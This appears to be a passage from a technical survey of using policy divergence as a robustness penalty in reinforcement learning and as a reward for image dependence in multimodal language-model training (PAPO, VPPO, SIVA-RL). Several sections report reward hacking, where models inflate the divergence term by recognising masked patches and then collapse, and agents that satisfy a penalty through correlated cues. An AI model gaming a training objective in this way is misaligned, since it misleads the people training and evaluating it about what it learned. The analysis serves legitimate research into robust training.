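Random transformations don't show how badly an agent could do in the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, imagine an adversary that shows the agent a false observation $\hat{s}$ instead of the true state $s$. The adversary must choose from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error, and the environment carries on from the true state. They prove that

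$$\max_{s}\big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi}(s)\big\} \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max_{s,a,s'} |R(s,a,s')|$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the expected return without the adversary, $\tilde V_\pi$ is the expected return against the strongest permitted adversary, and TV is total variation.

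Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Then $\alpha = 2(1 + 9{,}900) = 19{,}802$. If no permitted false observation shifts the action distribution by more than 0.001 in total variation, the agent loses at most 19.8. Returns in this setting lie between −100 and 100, so no agent can lose more than 200, and the bound is uninformative once the total variation exceeds 0.0101. Changing the probability of moving right from 0.51 to 0.49 gives a total variation of 0.02, which is already above that threshold.

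The bound is looser in some environments than in others. In an environment where the right action earns +1 and a single wrong action brings −1 at that step and every later one, an adversary that raises the probability of the wrong action from 0 to 0.001 lowers the return by about 18.2, close to the bound of 19.8. If a wrong action instead earns −1 only at that step, the same adversary lowers the return by 0.2, and the bound is 99 times the actual loss. Key2Door is more like the second case, since most wrong moves can be undone and only delay the agent by two time steps.

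Total variation is hard to compute for many continuous policies, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with its upper limit, $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. In the numerical example, the KL divergence must be below about 0.0002 nats for the bound to rule anything out.

The theorem applies to false observations but not to unfamiliar situations. An agent that ignores the key bit loses nothing when an adversary misreports it, and the bound is correctly zero. But the same agent fails at location 6 when it really has no key. A small divergence therefore does not protect against policy confounding, and may be a symptom of it.

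Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty on the largest divergence within $B(s)$ at each state the agent visits. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one version of this penalty raised the return from 734 to 1,224 under the strongest of five attacks, and from 3,168 to 3,704 without an attack. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that the policy's KL divergence between original and altered screens limits how much the return can differ between them.

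### Rewarding dependence on an image

Research on models that answer questions about images uses the opposite sign. The policy is a language model, and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The observation consists of the image, the question and the tokens so far. Training usually rewards only a correct final answer, so a correct guess from the question's wording gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the image.

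Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained this way and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, compares the model's output for the original image $I$ with its output for a copy $I_{\text{mask}}$ that typically has 60% of its patches blacked out. With $q$ for the question, the objective is

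$$J_{\mathrm{PAPO}} = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q, I) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big) - \eta_1 H(\pi) - \eta_2 H(\pi_{\text{mask}})$$

The GRPO algorithm samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards to compute advantages. The last two terms penalize the entropy of the model's output with each image.

PAPO raised average accuracy across nine sets of test questions from 47.9% to 49.9% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 58.8% to 61.7% for one with 7 billion. The larger model gained more on the four sets that depend most on the image, but three quarters of that gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 74% to 90%.

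PAPO's most striking result, a relative gain of 17.5%, was measured against a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that had collapsed late in training. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, stabilized DAPO with a small entropy penalty and found averages of 55.0% for DAPO and 55.3% for PAPO on a slightly different group of tests. Wang and colleagues do report an improvement over a DAPO baseline with their own entropy penalty, so PAPO's advantage may be real but much smaller than 17.5%.

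### What happens when the divergence grows too far

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing PAPO's extra term without reading images any better. Suppose it gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 with the original image and 0.05 with the masked one. With only two possible tokens, the divergence is 2.65 nats. If the model learns to recognize black patches and lowers the masked-image probability to one in a million, the divergence rises to 12.9 nats, while its answers about ordinary images stay the same.

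Wang and colleagues observed a similar failure, which they call hacking. When they raised the weight $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.04, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 34.4%, below the 47.9% without PAPO, and the entropy penalties did not prevent this. The larger model collapsed at 0.02 unless they added a safeguard, such as an entropy penalty. Collapsed models inserted unrelated words into their reasoning. Blacking out the whole image made the collapse happen sooner.

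The paper's formula for estimating the divergence from sampled tokens may have made matters worse. It computes $r - \ln r - 1$ with the ratio $r = \pi(o \mid q, I) / \pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})$ for a sampled output $o$, whereas the standard estimator of this KL divergence uses the inverse of that ratio. For a token 100 times as likely with the original image, the paper's formula gives 94.4 and the standard one gives 3.6. If the code follows the paper's formula, a few tokens with extreme ratios could dominate the training signal.

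Huang and colleagues use the divergence more cautiously. Their method, VPPO, gives each token a score

$$S(s_t, I) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, I) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, I')\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the question plus the tokens so far and $I'$ is a masked image. VPPO updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores in each answer, and gives more weight to answers with a high average score. It doesn't reward a high score as such. A wrong answer that depends heavily on the image gets a stronger push downward, just as a correct one gets a stronger push upward.

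A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5% accuracy with VPPO and 55.0% with DAPO. (The paper's headline gain of 19.2 points is over the model before any reinforcement learning.) Selecting tokens by their score, without the extra weighting, gave 57.1%, while selecting 40% of tokens at random gave 54.8%. This is good evidence that the scores identify useful tokens. But *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) reports that updating only image-dependent tokens did worse than updating all of them, so the benefit may depend on training details.

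### Choosing the sign for each example

Several papers refine these methods. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) explains why KL divergence is a better score than the change in entropy. A model may be confident of the wrong token without the image and equally confident of the right one with it, which leaves the entropy unchanged but gives a large divergence. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) combines image dependence with entropy and finds that together they indicate when a model's reasoning is collapsing. *PRPO* (2026) uses one divergence to measure dependence on the image and another to measure instability under tiny pixel changes. CICA, the method in *ASTERISM* (2026), extends the comparison to questions with several images and uses it to reweight advantages, without adding a loss term.

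*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single objective that rewards divergence from the output for a masked image and penalizes divergence from the output for a noisy image that still shows the same content. On a mixture of mathematical and medical questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7%, compared with 67.2% for PAPO and 65.4% for GRPO.

Using a fixed sign for each kind of change is still crude. In *SIVA-RL*, Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026) took 906 questions that a model had answered correctly and masked random parts of the images. The model still answered 37.1% of them correctly, and 32.2% when the image was completely black. PAPO's loss would push the outputs for the original and masked images apart in all these cases, including those where the mask had covered nothing important.

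SIVA-RL therefore lets the answers decide the sign. It swaps patches within an image and has a frozen copy of the model answer the question with both versions. If accuracy falls sharply, the loss pushes the divergence $D$ up to a margin $m_{\text{sen}}$. If accuracy hardly changes, the loss keeps $D$ below another margin, $m_{\text{inv}}$:

$$L_{\text{sen}} = \max(0,\, m_{\text{sen}} - D), \qquad L_{\text{inv}} = \max(0,\, D - m_{\text{inv}})$$

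Examples in between get little or no weight. Once $D$ exceeds $m_{\text{sen}}$, increasing it further brings no gain, which removes the incentive behind the hacking in PAPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 53.9% on the nine tests that Wang and colleagues used.

Tang and colleagues warn that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the altered part was irrelevant, since the model may have guessed from the question. In that case, $L_{\text{inv}}$ would reinforce the guessing. The same thing could happen in Key2Door with an agent that has the key but ignores the key bit. If an experimenter flips that bit in the agent's observation, the reward stays the same, and the rule would teach the agent to keep ignoring the bit.

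### Checking a policy after training on the divergence

If an agent trained only for reward has a high policy KL for the key, it probably learned to respond to the key because doing so helped it earn reward. But if the loss directly rewarded the divergence, the policy may instead have just learned to produce different outputs for those pairs.

For example, suppose the agent in Key2Door could also wait, and compare two policies. With the key at location 6, both move right with probability 0.90 and choose each of the other actions with probability 0.05. Without the key, the first moves left with probability 0.90, and the second waits with probability 0.90. Both have a policy KL of 2.46 nats, so the extra term rewards them equally, but only the first goes back for the key.

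An agent can also easily satisfy a penalty on sensitivity to one input by relying on a correlated one. An agent trained to ignore a game's clock, for example, may switch to the score, which rises at about the same rate. The divergence between its action distributions for different clock values then falls to zero, although the agent still relies on a cue that should not matter.

Zhang and colleagues' Hopper results show how much the choice of test can matter. One of their attacks searches for the false observation that maximizes the KL divergence, which their penalty keeps small. Another searches for the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.

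| Attack on the Hopper agent | PPO | PPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the KL divergence | 1,505 | 3,443 |
| Minimizes the estimated value of the action | 779 | 1,236 |

The penalty nearly solves the problem under the first attack, but the second shows that small changes in the action can still do great damage if they go in the wrong direction. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang and Chen (2021) later trained an adversary much stronger than earlier attacks. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) found that ordinary training produced more robust policies than the leading adversarial methods when the inputs changed in more natural ways.

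An independent check can still use the divergence if its pairs of observations differ from those in the loss. Raileanu and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Procgen screens with backgrounds from other games, a change they had not used in training. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the action distributions was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that chooses its transformations automatically. The penalty therefore reduced sensitivity to this change, though much of the sensitivity remained.

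Another check is to measure performance without the input. Gao and colleagues removed the images from their test questions and found that a GRPO model did almost as well as before. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a model with gray canvases in place of the images, then tested it with real ones. On the paper's own task, this model gained essentially nothing from training, and models trained on real images scored zero when the test images were gray. On Geometry3K, however, training without images produced much of the usual improvement. Higher accuracy on Geometry3K, one of the tests for PAPO, VPPO and SIVA-RL, is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to read diagrams.

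Blank images are unfamiliar inputs, so a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to how it uses ordinary ones. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes a better test, which replaces a medical image with a similar one that has a different correct answer. The model passes only if it switches to the new correct answer. Starting an agent at location 6 without the key tests the same ability, if the training loss never used that state. The medical study also trains its own model on such image pairs, so that model's success on pairs of this kind is not independent evidence.
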